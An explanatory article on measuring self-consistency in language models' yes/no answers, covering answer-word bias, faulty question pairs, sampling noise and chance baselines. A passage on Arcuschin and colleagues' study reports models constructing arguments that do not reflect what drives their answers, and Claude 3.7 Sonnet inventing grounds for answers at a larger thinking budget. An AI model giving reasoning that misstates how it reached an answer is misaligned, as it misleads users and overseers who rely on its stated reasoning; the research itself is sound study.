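A model that prefers yes could be favoring the word "yes", the option that comes first in the prompt, or an affirmative verdict. These coincide in an ordinary yes/no question. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated them with 1.35 million calls to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 configurations, which differed mainly in how much reasoning Huang requested. Huang used 20 moral dilemmas, but the main results cover 18 because some models refused to answer two about veterinary care.

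Each dilemma ended with a question such as "Do you APPROVE" of a course of action, and a second version changed only that word to "OPPOSE". Huang also varied whether the instruction mentioned "yes" or "no" first. The contrast for a pair equals 2p − 1, and runs from −1 for a model that always answers no to +1 for one that always answers yes.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off had the largest contrast, −0.91 when "yes" came first. This corresponds to a yes-rate of 4.5%, so the model must have contradicted itself on at least 91% of those pairs. When "no" came first, the contrast was −0.49. The average of the two, −0.70, is the effect of the word itself. Half the difference, −0.21, is the effect of position, here a bias towards the word that came last. The exact sizes are uncertain because Huang could extract complete sets of answers for only 43% of the planned comparisons. With reasoning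 on, the contrast moved 0.70 closer to zero.

Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels to separate a preference for a word from a preference for a verdict. In some versions A meant yes and B meant no, in others the reverse, and the order of the labels also varied. Averaging over these versions cancels any preference for a letter or position and leaves what Huang calls verdict attachment. For Sonnet 4.5 it was +0.04, indistinguishable from zero, so the model's earlier bias was against the word "yes" rather than toward approving or opposing.

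GPT-5.6-Luna with no reasoning showed the opposite pattern. Its contrast on ordinary yes/no questions was −0.08, with an interval that included zero. On the lettered questions, its verdict attachment was +0.42, meaning it gave the affirmative verdict about 71% of the time. The effect ranged from +0.16 to +0.42 across all five sets of labels and all three levels of reasoning. On the lettered questions, it fell to +0.32 at low reasoning effort and +0.22 at high.

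| | Sonnet 4.5, reasoning off | GPT-5.6-Luna, no reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contrast on yes/no questions, "yes" first | −0.91 | −0.08 |
| Part due to the word | −0.70 | −0.03 |
| Verdict attachment with A/B labels | +0.04 | +0.42 |

Huang argues that a balanced yes/no test therefore ranks the two models in the wrong order, since Luna passes it and the test cannot detect Luna's largest bias. That is a serious problem for someone studying a model's values, but it matters less for someone who needs a baseline for a yes/no test, because the baseline depends on how often the model says yes in that test. Luna's baseline is close to that of a coin flip. Switching to lettered answers to avoid a yes/no bias is risky, because it would have helped with Sonnet 4.5 but given Luna a bias it did not otherwise show.

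Luna's verdict attachment also depends on the wording. In a follow-up, Huang rewrote the whole question instead of swapping one verb, so that answering yes meant endorsing one course of action in one version and the rival course in the other. The attachment shrank to between +0.07 and +0.13, and the intervals included zero. Part of the original effect may therefore come from the words "approve" and "oppose".

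Answer preferences were nevertheless widespread. All 23 configurations had at least one component whose interval excluded zero, and 20 still did after correcting for the number of comparisons and excluding very small effects.

All of these are value judgments, so a contradiction here is not a factual error. A model that neither approves nor opposes may be undecided, in which case answering no to both questions is honest. Huang offers some evidence that indecision is not the main explanation. When the models could state a decision in their own words, they committed to one course in 97.5% of responses. Sonnet 4.5's preference for "no" also largely disappeared when arbitrary labels replaced the words "yes" and "no", which neutrality would not explain. But even if all of these contradictions are real, they don't measure how often the models hallucinate.

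### Why the preference shows up on uncertain questions

Averages across a test conceal where the preference acts. For a single dilemma, let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses one particular course when "yes" endorses it, and p₋ the probability that it endorses the same course when "no" does. Huang defines

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1 and b = p₊ − p₋.

Here z is the model's stance, with the preference for an answer cancelled out, and b is the preference, with the stance cancelled out.

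Huang sent every question as a separate request, so the two answers to a given dilemma are independent. They contradict each other when the model endorses the course in one version and rejects it in the other, which happens with probability p₊(1 − p₋) + p₋(1 − p₊). Substituting p₊ = (1 + z + b)/2 and p₋ = (1 + z − b)/2 turns this into

contradiction rate = (1 − z^2 + b^2)/2.

A model with a firm stance (z = 1 or z = −1, which forces b to be 0) never contradicts itself. A model that always gives the same answer (b = 1 or b = −1, with z = 0) contradicts itself on every pair. The inconsistency rate is 50% whenever z and b are equal in size. If both are 0, the model answers each question as if flipping a fair coin. If both are 0.5, it answers one question the same way every time and the other at random.

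The formula also applies to an opposite pair about facts, with z as the strength of the model's belief. The biased guesser is the special case with z = 0 and b = 2p − 1. The formula applies to one pair at a time, so using averages over many pairs can give a wrong result. If a model is certain of one side in half the dilemmas and of the other side in the rest, its average z is 0 and the formula would give an inconsistency rate of 50%, although the model never contradicts itself.

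In Huang's data, b was large where a model was nearly undecided and close to zero where it had a firm view. Huang describes this with two curves,

p₊ = σ((θ + m)/s) and p₋ = σ((θ − m)/s), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The stance θ runs from −1 to 1 and comes from separate questions in which the model rated each course on a numerical scale. The strength of the preference is m, and s describes how gradually the answers change as θ changes.

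Suppose m and s are both 0.2 on two dilemmas, so the model's underlying preference is the same in each. On the first, the model is undecided (θ = 0). There p₊ is 73% and p₋ is 27%, so it contradicts itself 61% of the time. On the second, the model is wholly committed (θ = 1). Both probabilities are above 98%, and it contradicts itself 2% of the time.

A contrast near zero therefore doesn't always mean that a model is unbiased. GPT-5.4-mini with no reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas and still showed almost no preference for either word, so it appears to be unbiased. Gemini 3 Flash also had a contrast near zero, but it was close to undecided on only three dilemmas, and the fitted curves suggest a pull towards "no" and an opposing pull towards whichever option came first. On a factual test, the closest equivalent of an undecided dilemma is a question whose answer the model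 doesn't know. A strongly biased model could look neutral on a set of easy questions, and a baseline calculated from its yes-rate on that set would be too low for opposite pairs on a harder one.

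## Pairs that only look contradictory

Every baseline so far assumes that the answers an evaluator scores as contradictory really are. If the evaluator misjudges which answers can both be true, it may score two correct answers as a contradiction.

### Ties, vague terms and false assumptions

"Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" form an opposite pair only if X and Y differ in size. If they are equal, the correct answer to both is no, which makes the pair exclusive. An evaluator who scores it as opposite will record a contradiction when a model correctly answers no to both. Near-ties cause the same problem when sources disagree. For example, page counts vary between editions of a book, so either of two novels of similar length might be the longer one.

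When a question uses a vague term, yes can be the right answer to both questions in a pair. San Jose has more people than San Francisco within its city limits, but San Francisco has the larger metropolitan area. If a model answers yes when asked whether San Jose is bigger than San Francisco, and yes again when asked the reverse, it may have used a different definition of "bigger" each time.

Switching definitions is still a fault if the question has a natural reading. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to both questions about the Ajay River and the Salar de Arizaro. It compared hemispheres for the first but objected to the second that "south of" means little for places on different continents. To check whether such objections explained their results, Arcuschin and colleagues built 2,650 new pairs in which places compared by latitude had nearly the same longitude, and vice versa. The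 main findings held for all six models they tested.

A false assumption can also make "no" the correct answer to both questions in a pair. Einstein won only one Nobel Prize, so the answer is no to both "Did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize before 1930?" and "Did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize in 1930 or later?" A model that answers yes to one and no to the other looks consistent, but its yes implies a second prize that Einstein never won. Scoring such pairs for consistency can therefore reward a hallucination and penalize a model that avoids it. Hasan and colleagues cite evidence that language models tend to accept false assumptions.

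### When "no" confirms a negative

Suppose someone who believes the Ajay is north of the Salar is asked, "Is the Ajay not south of the Salar?" They might say "no", meaning it is not south, or "yes", meaning the questioner is right. *Non-Sentential Utterances in Dialogue* (2015) gives a formal rule in which "no" reverses a positive question but leaves a negative one unchanged. Since "yes" affirms whatever the question contains, both answers to a negative question can express the same belief.

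Languages also differ in how speakers answer negative questions. In Japanese, *hai* ("yes") in reply to a neutral negative question confirms the negative, while German has *doch* and French has *si* to reject it.

*Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026) measured how much this matters for language models. The researchers collected 1.1 million replies from eight models in six languages to questions about short moral stories, such as "Was what Finn did wrong?" and "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" Some prompts asked for a sentence beginning with yes or no. The researchers used a fixed rule to interpret the opening word and another model to interpret the whole sentence.

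Reading only the first word of a reply and reading the whole sentence gave different answers for 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative ones. When Huang and colleagues re-examined the conflicting replies to negative questions with stronger judge settings, the results agreed with the whole-sentence reading at least 93% of the time. The models' positions had mostly stayed the same, but their use of "yes" had changed. An evaluator who paired each plain question with its negative version and read only the first word could report an inconsistency rate of roughly 30% for a model whose full answers never contradicted each other.

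Negative questions also change the yes-rate. All 48 combinations of model and language leaned towards "no" on the plain questions, but 19 leaned towards "yes" on the negative ones. A yes-rate measured on plain questions can therefore give the wrong baseline for negative ones.

### How much faulty pairs inflate the rate

Suppose a share s of the pairs is faulty and the evaluator always scores these as contradictory. If the true inconsistency rate on the sound pairs is D_true, the observed rate is

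D = s + (1 − s) × D_true.

If s = 5% and D_true = 2%, the observed rate is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 6.9%. Faulty pairs account for 5 of those 6.9 points, or about 72% of the recorded contradictions.

The same faults matter much less for a weak model. If its true rate is 40%, the observed rate is 43%. But the faults can hide large relative differences between good models. True rates of 1% and 4% become 6.0% and 8.8%, so a rate four times as high appears only about 1.5 times as high.

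Faulty pairs also penalize a model that knows the answers more than one that guesses. When two things are the same size but the pair is scored as if the answers must be opposite, a model that knows the sizes answers "no" to both questions and is always marked as contradicting itself. A model that guesses at random is still marked inconsistent 50% of the time, the same as on sound pairs. Ties therefore make a good model look closer to chance than it is. They also make it look biased towards "no", because it answered "no" twice in every pair wrongly marked as a contradiction.

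An evaluator can estimate the damage by checking a random sample of the recorded contradictions by hand. This takes less work than checking the whole test, because the faulty pairs are concentrated there. If a share f of the contradictions turns out to come from faulty pairs, the true rate is

D_true = D(1 − f)/(1 − fD).

With D = 6.9% and f = 72%, the formula recovers a true rate of about 2%. It assumes that every faulty pair produced a contradiction, so it works best for models that answer most questions correctly.

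### Sound pairs that a model misreads

Sometimes the pair is well constructed but the model mishandles the wording. Its answers then do contradict each other, but this does not show that the model lacks the relevant fact.

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any city except Madrid would be a good answer to the second question. The questions came from six collections covering facts, logic and images. When a model had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated question 37.4% to 71.1% of the time. The figure was 52.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 39.7% for Claude Sonnet 5.

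Lack of knowledge does not explain these errors well. On average across the six open-weight models, repetition was more common when the model was more confident in its original answer. Yoon and colleagues found that models handle "not" by suppressing the original answer and promoting a favored alternative, and that the suppression is sometimes too weak. They then trained Gemma 3 12B to make a stronger correction when it was more confident. On five collections not used for training, repetition fell from 53% to 15%. Accuracy on the original questions stayed at about 37%, so the drop did not come from the model knowing more.

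These questions were open-ended, so the percentages can't be converted into inconsistency rates for yes/no pairs. "What is not the capital of Spain?" is also an odd question, and a model might answer as if the "not" were a mistake.

Hasan and colleagues' test of reasoning with words like "probably" is closer to the yes/no case. They asked whether each conclusion followed from the premises, then asked again in negated form. The prompts contained all the information needed, so a missing fact could not explain the errors. The original questions began with "Is it true that" and the negated ones with "Is it false that", because a question beginning "Is it not probable that" can sound like an invitation to agree.

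Even with this more neutral wording, accuracy across the 29 models fell from 71.0% to 58.4% under negation. In an opposite pair, exactly one of two contradictory answers is right, so the inconsistency rate must be at least as large as the gap in accuracy. Here the minimum is about 12%, ignoring the few answers that were neither yes nor no. For "Does it follow that" and "Does it not follow that", accuracy was 67.7% and 29.2%, so the minimum is about 38%.

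Some of that larger gap may come from the ambiguity of "not". Hasan and colleagues compared questions containing "incorrect" or "invalid" with otherwise identical ones containing "not correct" or "not valid". Average accuracy was 52.3% with the prefix "in-" and 33.6% with "not".

| Model | Accuracy with "incorrect/invalid" | Accuracy with "not correct/not valid" | Yes-rate with "incorrect/invalid" | Yes-rate with "not correct/not valid" |
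| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 17.5% | 23.5% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 20.8% | 10.0% | 66.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 77.6% | 13.7% | 9.9% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 35.1% | 35.9% | 82.7% | 88.2% |

An accuracy of 17.5% is far below guessing, so Sonnet was not answering at random. It probably took "Is it not correct that...?" to mean "It is correct, isn't it?" On that reading, about 82% of its answers were right. These contradictions would then come from an ambiguous question rather than poor reasoning. But ambiguity alone does not explain the results, because "Is it not probable that...?" is open to the same reading, and accuracy on it was 56.5%, about the same as with "Is it false that".

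Rewording a question can change the answer even without adding "not". In *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026) reworded yes/no questions using synonyms, antonyms, and milder or stronger phrases that seek agreement. Many models said yes more often when the wording sought agreement, and models were especially vulnerable to antonyms. If both questions in an opposite pair seek agreement, the wording alone may produce yes-yes contradictions. Many antonyms also leave a middle ground. Lukewarm soup is neither hot nor cold, so a hot/cold pair is only exclusive, and two no answers can both be correct.

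Ahn and Yin (2025), in *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*, tested a related reversal on multiple-choice questions. They gave six models a list of candidate answers and asked for the correct ones, then separately for the incorrect ones. In one case GPT-4 picked option C as correct and then listed C, D and E as incorrect. Their score compares the options a model chose as correct with the options it did not list as incorrect. It runs from 0 for identical sets to 100 for sets with nothing in common. The average score over three collections of mathematical and scientific questions ranged from 40.0 for GPT-4 to 79.6 for Llama 3 8B.

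Ahn and Yin give no chance baseline, but we can calculate one for a guesser that picks one of five options at random as correct and, when asked for the incorrect ones, lists all but one, again chosen at random. The option it leaves out matches the one it picked as correct one time in five, so its average inconsistency score is 80. On one of the collections, which has four options per question, it would score 75. Llama 3 was therefore about as inconsistent as this guesser.

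The scores partly reflect trouble with negation. Across the six models, they correlated at 0.67 with error rates on a separate negation test, and GPT-4's score fell when the prompt explained what "incorrect options" meant. But the score also counts omissions. If a model picks C as correct and then lists only D and E as incorrect, it scores 50, although it has not contradicted itself. Empty or invalid answers raise the score too, and the open-weight models often produced them.

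A model that checks other models' answers can also misread "not". In *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, Seo, Moon and Lim (2025) had small open-weight models judge whether statements were hallucinated, before and after adding "not" and reversing the correct label. On one set of question-answering examples, Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 76.5% to 55.3%. If an evaluator uses such a model to look for contradictions, the model may report some that don't exist.

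### Checking the pairs

For comparisons, an evaluator can avoid negation by reversing the order of the items, as in the questions about the Ajay and the Salar. Both questions use the same words, so a contradiction cannot come from "not" or from an antonym. This only works if the relation has a direction, because swapping the items in "Is X next to Y?" doesn't change the meaning.

Reversing the question does not remove ties, so the two values must also be far enough apart. Arcuschin and colleagues required differences of at least 1 degree for city coordinates, 10 degrees for large natural features and 2 years for release dates. They kept only items whose values they could find in at least two sources, and avoided longitudes near the line where east meets west. They then used a model to screen out ambiguous questions and pairs in which two yeses or two noes would not be contradictory.

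Screening by a model can be too strict. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna check 126,756 negated questions, and it rejected 17.13% of them, including 5.07% of the total for ambiguity. Three of the researchers also checked a sample of 240, and the model had labeled at least 20 of these ambiguous when most of the three found them clear. Most of the other problems it flagged concerned "never", which suggests time, so "What is never the capital of India?" is not quite the negative of the original question.

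Screening can also miss faults. Seo and colleagues kept a negated example only if three runs of GPT-4o all approved it. This step and some balancing of the labels left 1,950 of 6,257 examples. The researchers then read all 1,950 and corrected the 27 (1.4%) that were nonsensical or factually wrong. If a similar share of yes/no pairs were faulty and always scored as contradictory, a model with a true inconsistency rate of 1% would appear to have a rate of 2.4%.

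Evaluators can also let the model answer that two items are equal. Only three of the nine possible combinations of answers are then consistent (yes-no, no-yes and equal-equal), so the chance-level baseline for a responder choosing uniformly at random rises from 50% to 67%. An "N/A" option serves a similar purpose for questions with no clear answer. When Arcuschin and colleagues added one, most models gave slightly fewer systematically contradictory answers, but the problem remained.

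## Repeated sampling and counting rules

A model can contradict itself on a sound pair because its answers vary. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word and usually picks one at random using those probabilities. If "yes" has a probability of 80%, the model will answer no about one time in five. The temperature setting controls how often it picks less likely words. At temperature zero the model should always choose the most likely word, but Fluri and colleagues note that the answers from OpenAI's models varied somewhat even then.

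Suppose a model answers each question in an opposite pair correctly 80% of the time. It contradicts itself when exactly one answer is right, which happens 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time if the evaluator asks each question once. If the evaluator asks each question many times and takes the majority answer, both majority answers are correct and the contradiction disappears.

Another model could also score 32% by always contradicting itself on 32% of pairs and never on the rest. One draw per question can't distinguish these two models, but a majority vote over repeated draws can, because it lowers the score to 0% for the model whose answers vary between draws and leaves the other at 32%.

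A majority vote over a few answers removes only part of the noise. The wavering model's inconsistency rate falls to 19% with three answers per question, 11% with five and 2% with eleven. An odd number of answers avoids ties, which a coin-flipper would produce on about a quarter of questions with ten answers each.

Repeated sampling can also raise the rate. An evaluator could draw ten answers to each question in a pair, match them one to one, and count the pair as inconsistent if any of the ten matches is a contradiction. The wavering model scores 98% under that rule. Its rate is therefore 0%, 32% or 98%, depending only on how the evaluator counts.

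The right counting rule depends on the purpose. The single-draw rate shows how often people who ask each question once would get contradictory answers. Fluri and colleagues argue that nobody should trust a model in high-stakes settings if randomness alone often makes it contradict itself. Majority votes are more useful for finding out whether the model has a settled answer.

### Splitting the rate into noise and stable contradiction

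Let a and b be the probabilities that a model correctly answers the two questions in an opposite pair. Its single-draw inconsistency rate on that pair is a(1 − b) + b(1 − a), which can be rewritten as

D = a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) + (a − b)^2.

The first two terms are sampling noise. If an evaluator asks the first question twice, the two answers differ with probability 2a(1 − a). The noise is the average of this rate and the same rate for the second question. The last term is the stable part, which arises because the model is right more often on one question than on the other. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem et al., 2026) derives a version of this formula for three possible answers.

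For the model that is right 80% of the time on both questions, all 32 points are noise (0.16 + 0.16). Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers about the Ajay River and the Salar de Arizaro show both noise and stable inconsistency. Arcuschin and colleagues asked it each question 200 times. It correctly said no 198 times when asked whether the Ajay is south of the Salar, but it also said no 126 times when asked the reverse, where the correct answer is yes. With a = 0.99 and b = 0.37, the single-draw rate is 62.7%, of which 24.3 points are noise and 38.4 are stable.

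An evaluator can estimate the noise by asking every question at least twice, but subtracting it can hide a responder's ignorance. A coin-flipper, for example, has a = b = 0.5, so its entire 50% inconsistency rate is noise, and subtracting that noise would give it a perfect score.

Majority voting also changes the chance-level baseline for a biased guesser. A fair coin still contradicts itself on 50% of opposite pairs, because its majority answer is also a coin flip. A guesser that says yes 60% of the time contradicts itself on 52% of opposite pairs in single draws, 63% with eleven votes per question, and nearly 100% with very many votes, because voting amplifies its preference for yes. On equivalent pairs, its rate falls from 48% to 37% and then towards zero. An evaluator who reports a rate based on majority votes should therefore calculate the biased guesser's baseline from the yes-rate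 of the majority answers, which in this example is about 75% with eleven votes.

### How much answers vary in practice

*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (Pinhanez, Cavalin et al., 2025) measured this variation by asking open-weight models each multiple-choice question ten times. A model counted as sure of an answer if it chose the same option at least nine times.

| Model | Share of questions with a sure answer, temperature 0.3 | Share with a sure answer, temperature 1.0 | Accuracy, temperature 0.3 | Accuracy, temperature 1.0 |
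| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 79% | 50% | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | 96% | 87% | 82.6% | 82.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 94% | 80.5% | 80.5% |

The larger models varied much less, though all of these models are now old. Accuracy hardly changed with temperature, so accuracy alone would not reveal how unstable the small model's answers had become. At the lower temperature, Llama 3.3 70B gave stable but wrong answers to 18% of the questions.

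Requiring at least nine of ten samples to agree is a strict test. A model that gives the same answer 80% of the time passes it on only 38% of questions. Random guessing passes about 2% of the time on yes/no questions, compared with about 0.01% on questions with four options.

Fluri and colleagues checked in 2023 whether randomness could explain the contradictions they had found in forecasts by GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They asked for the probability of a future event in four wordings and counted a strong violation if the highest and lowest forecasts differed by more than 0.2. GPT-3.5-turbo's forecasts had strong violations on 30.8% of 104 questions, and GPT-4's on 12.5%. As a control, they asked each question four times in the same wording. Randomness accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations.

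The control needed four repetitions because the gap between the highest and lowest answers tends to grow with the number of answers. Two repetitions would have understated the noise. Each forecast was also the median of several runs, which already reduced the noise, so the result doesn't show that noise would be small in single runs.

Fluri and colleagues give no chance baseline for these forecasts. A responder that picked a random probability between 0 and 1 for each wording would commit a strong violation on 97% of the questions. Another of their tests checks whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1, and there the random responder would commit a strong violation on 64% of the questions. GPT-3.5-turbo's rate on that test was 52.6%, not far below the random rate, while GPT-4's was 10.9%. But a responder that always said 50% would commit no violations on either test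 without knowing anything, so a low rate alone does not show skill.

### Ten answers per question and three criteria

Arcuschin and colleagues used repeated sampling to look for stable contradictions. They wanted to know whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answer. If a model argues for "no" on both questions in an opposite pair, something other than the stated argument may be driving the answers.

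Their current dataset has 4,834 opposite pairs, each made by reversing a comparison such as whether Lota in Chile has a larger area than Buffalo, New York. They chose fairly obscure items to make the questions harder. Each model answered every question ten times at temperature 0.7, reasoning step by step, for nearly 97,000 answers per model. Another model then labeled each answer yes, no or unknown.

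They flagged a pair only if it met three criteria:

1. The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points. If every answer is yes or no, this means that at least 15 of the 20 answers were the same.
2. The model leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 percentage points across the pair's whole group, which contains all the pairs about one property in one direction, such as which of two books has fewer pages.
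3. The question with lower accuracy was the one whose correct answer went against that lean. In a group that leans towards yes, the model must do worse on the question whose correct answer is no.

The study covered 16 models and settings. These are some of the results:

| Model | Flagged pairs |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
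| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no thinking | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 64,000-token thinking budget | 0.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1,024-token thinking budget | 0.04% |

All of these models are now at least a generation old. The lowest rate, 0.04%, represents two pairs. Accuracy alone doesn't explain the rates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about as accurate as Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking, but only 0.45% of its pairs were flagged.

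An earlier version of the study reported a rate of 16.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, nearly nine times the rate in the current version. Arcuschin and colleagues then removed many ambiguous pairs, which lowered the range across all models from 3.2–19.6% to 0.04–13.5%. Figures from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate rose from 0.04% with a thinking budget of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) to 0.25% with 64,000. Much of the difference seems to come from the model abstaining more often at the smaller budget, rather than answering more consistently. It gave at least one "unknown" answer on 27.1% of the questions at the smaller budget, compared with 6.5% at the larger one. About 80% of the pairs flagged at the larger budget had at least one "unknown" at the smaller. Arcuschin and colleagues read some of these cases and found that the model declined to answer for lack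 of information at the smaller budget, but invented grounds for a yes or a no at the larger one.

When models could also answer "N/A", Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate fell from 7.42% to 4.76%, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose from 1.84% to 2.01%.

### Are the flagged contradictions stable?

Even with ten answers per question, a few of the thousands of pairs will cross the threshold by chance. Arcuschin and colleagues tested this on the eight models and settings with low rates by drawing 100 answers to each question in the flagged pairs. On average, 76% of the pairs still met the criteria.

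That average gives every model equal weight, including two that kept 100% of their flagged pairs but had only two and seven such pairs. Without those two models, the average is 69%. So for models with low rates, nearly a third of the flagged pairs may have been flagged by chance. The rates aren't necessarily a third too high, though, because the check covered only pairs that had already been flagged. Other pairs may have missed the threshold by chance and would have been flagged with more answers.

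The overall rates varied less than the results for individual pairs. Using only five of the ten answers changed the overall rates by 0.4 percentage points on average and by 1.2 at most. GPT-4o-mini's rate stayed between 12.7% and 13.7% as the temperature varied from 0.3 to 1.0.

Arcuschin and colleagues think a bias in how these models respond to a type of question determines their answer, and the models then construct an argument for it. Another possible explanation they offer is that reversing a question changes which facts the model recalls. A model might recall one release date for a film when its title comes first and another when it comes second, and its written reasoning would still reflect how it reached each answer.

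The breakdown by Arcuschin and colleagues is consistent with both explanations. In the typical model, 18% of flagged pairs showed a change of argument with no change in the facts, as with the Ajay and the Salar, and different recall can't explain those. In 52%, the only pattern was a change in the facts, which different recall could explain. Arcuschin and colleagues reply that the changes are selective, with the correct value appearing for one question and a false one for its reverse. But any pair in which recall failed on only one side would look the same, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds.

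A separate experiment gives better support for bias. A simple statistical model could predict about two thirds of the variation in how often Llama 3.3 70B said yes to different types of question, based on Llama's internal activity before it began to reason. The lean towards yes or no was therefore partly present before Llama had written down any facts. However, the experiment did not change this activity to test whether the early lean causes the final answer.

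### What guessers would score under the three criteria

GPT-4o-mini's 13.49% is not comparable to the 50% baseline for opposite pairs, because guessers score very differently under these criteria. The gap between the two figures therefore does not show that the model did far better than chance.

A fair coin meets the first criterion on 4.1% of pairs, which is the chance that at least 15 of 20 flips land on the same side. It almost never meets the second, because a full group of 100 pairs has 2,000 answers, and the coin's yes-rate over that many flips would differ from 50% by 5 percentage points or more in fewer than one group in 100,000. The coin's rate is therefore practically zero, lower than that of every model in the study.

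A guesser that says yes 70% of the time does so often enough to meet the second criterion. The criteria then flag every pair on which it says yes at least 15 times out of 20, which is about 42% of pairs. With a single draw per question, it would contradict itself on 58% of pairs.

| Responder | Single draws | Majority of 11 answers | Three criteria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right 80% of the time on both questions | 32% | 2% | about 0% |
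| Fair coin | 50% | 50% | about 0% |
| Guesser, 60% yes | 52% | 63% | 13% |
| Guesser, 70% yes | 58% | 86% | 42% |
| Guesser, 80% yes | 68% | 98% | 80% |
| Guesser, 90% yes | 82% | 99.9% | 99% |

GPT-4o-mini's 13.49% is about what a guesser with a 60% yes-rate would score. The rate alone doesn't show whether the model was guessing, because a model that knows most of the answers and has a strong bias on the rest could reach the same figure. A result near zero is no more informative, since it could come from a model that knows the answers or from coin flips, and only accuracy would distinguish the two.

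The criteria can also miss stable contradictions. If a model always says yes to both questions on half the pairs in a group and no to both on the other half, it contradicts itself every time. But its overall yes-rate is 50%, so the group shows no lean and none of its pairs count. Arcuschin and colleagues chose strict criteria because they were looking for systematic bias. Their percentages are best read as the share of pairs with strong evidence of that bias and should not be compared with a 50% baseline.

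### Judging 57 rules together and one at a time

A high rate can be just as hard to interpret. Liao and colleagues studied judge models, which decide whether another model's response breaks a set of rules. They used 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, and 500 exchanges between a user and an AI system. Each judge could answer yes, unsure or no.

The judge first received all 57 rules in one request and decided whether a response broke any of them. It then judged each rule in a separate request. A response that breaks one rule breaks the set, so the verdict on the whole set should match the most severe of the 57 separate verdicts, where yes ranks above unsure and unsure above no. The inconsistency rate is the share of cases in which these two verdicts differ, averaged over five draws at temperature 1.

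In one case, an AI system had told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested doses. Claude Haiku 5.5 classified this answer as a violation when given only the rule against regulated advice, but found no violation when given all 57 rules.

Olmo-3-32B had an inconsistency rate of 75.1% with a simple prompt and 72.4% with a prompt that encouraged it to go through the rules one by one. When it had to write down a verdict on every rule before giving its final verdict, the rate was 65.6%. Across the six judges and three prompts, the rates ranged from 38.2% to 75.1%.

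The chance level depends heavily on the guesser. A guesser that picks yes, unsure or no with equal probability will almost certainly say yes to at least one of 57 rules when asked about each separately. When asked a single question about the whole set, it says yes a third of the time, so its inconsistency rate is 67%. Compared with this guesser, Olmo did worse with two prompts and about as well with the third.

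But a judge that finds violations in a third of cases at random is not very realistic. A judge that answers yes to a random 5% of questions and no to the rest will answer yes to at least one of the 57 rules in 95% of cases, but to the whole set in only 5%, so its inconsistency rate is 90%. A judge that always answers no scores 0%. For guessers that answer only yes or no, the rate can be anything from 0% to about 92%. A fair baseline for Olmo would have to start from how often it gave each verdict on the whole set, and how often each verdict was the most severe of the verdicts it gave on the separate rules.

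Liao and colleagues found that inconsistency also grew with the number of rules, from roughly 10–30% with two rules to 40–80% with all 57. The guesser that says yes 5% of the time would show the same pattern, with inconsistency rising from 14% to 90%, because each extra rule gives it another chance to say yes at random.

To rule out stray answers, they took the median of five draws for each verdict, much like a majority vote. For the 5% guesser, this would cut the inconsistency rate with 57 rules from 90% to about 6%, since it would rarely say yes to the same rule at least three times out of five. The judges' rates barely changed, so most of their inconsistency is stable. Nearly all of it comes from the judges being stricter about a rule when they see it alone.

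Taking medians removes noise but not bias. A judge that ignored the responses, always answering yes to "Be concise and conversational" alone and no to the full set of rules, would have an inconsistency rate of 100% under either method. Style rules, including this one, had some of the largest shifts.

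## Correcting an observed rate and testing it against chance

An evaluator who knows the observed inconsistency rate D and the chance-level baseline D0 can combine them into one score, the chance-corrected consistency:

chance-corrected consistency = 1 − D/D0

The score is 1 if the model never contradicts itself, 0 if it does so as often as the guesser behind the baseline, and negative if it does so more often. The same inconsistency rate of 15% can produce very different scores:

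| Pairs and guesser | D0 | Score when D = 15% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equivalent pairs, yes-rate of 50% | 50% | 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70 |
| Implication pairs, fair coin | 25% | 1 − 0.15/0.25 = 0.40 |
| Equivalent pairs, yes-rate of 90% | 18% | 1 − 0.15/0.18 = 0.17 |

A model would score 0.70 if it answered 70% of the pairs consistently and guessed on the other 30%, since it would contradict itself on half of those. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for two image classifiers. If one classifier copies a share of the other's answers and otherwise guesses with the same preferences, the corrected score equals the share it copies. The copied answers can all be wrong, so the score does not measure accuracy.

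This reading can fail if a model is biased only when it doesn't know the answer. A model that knows the answers to half the opposite pairs and says yes to everything else has an inconsistency rate of 50% and a yes-rate of 75%. The baseline is 62.5% and the score is only 0.20, although the model knows the answers to half the pairs.

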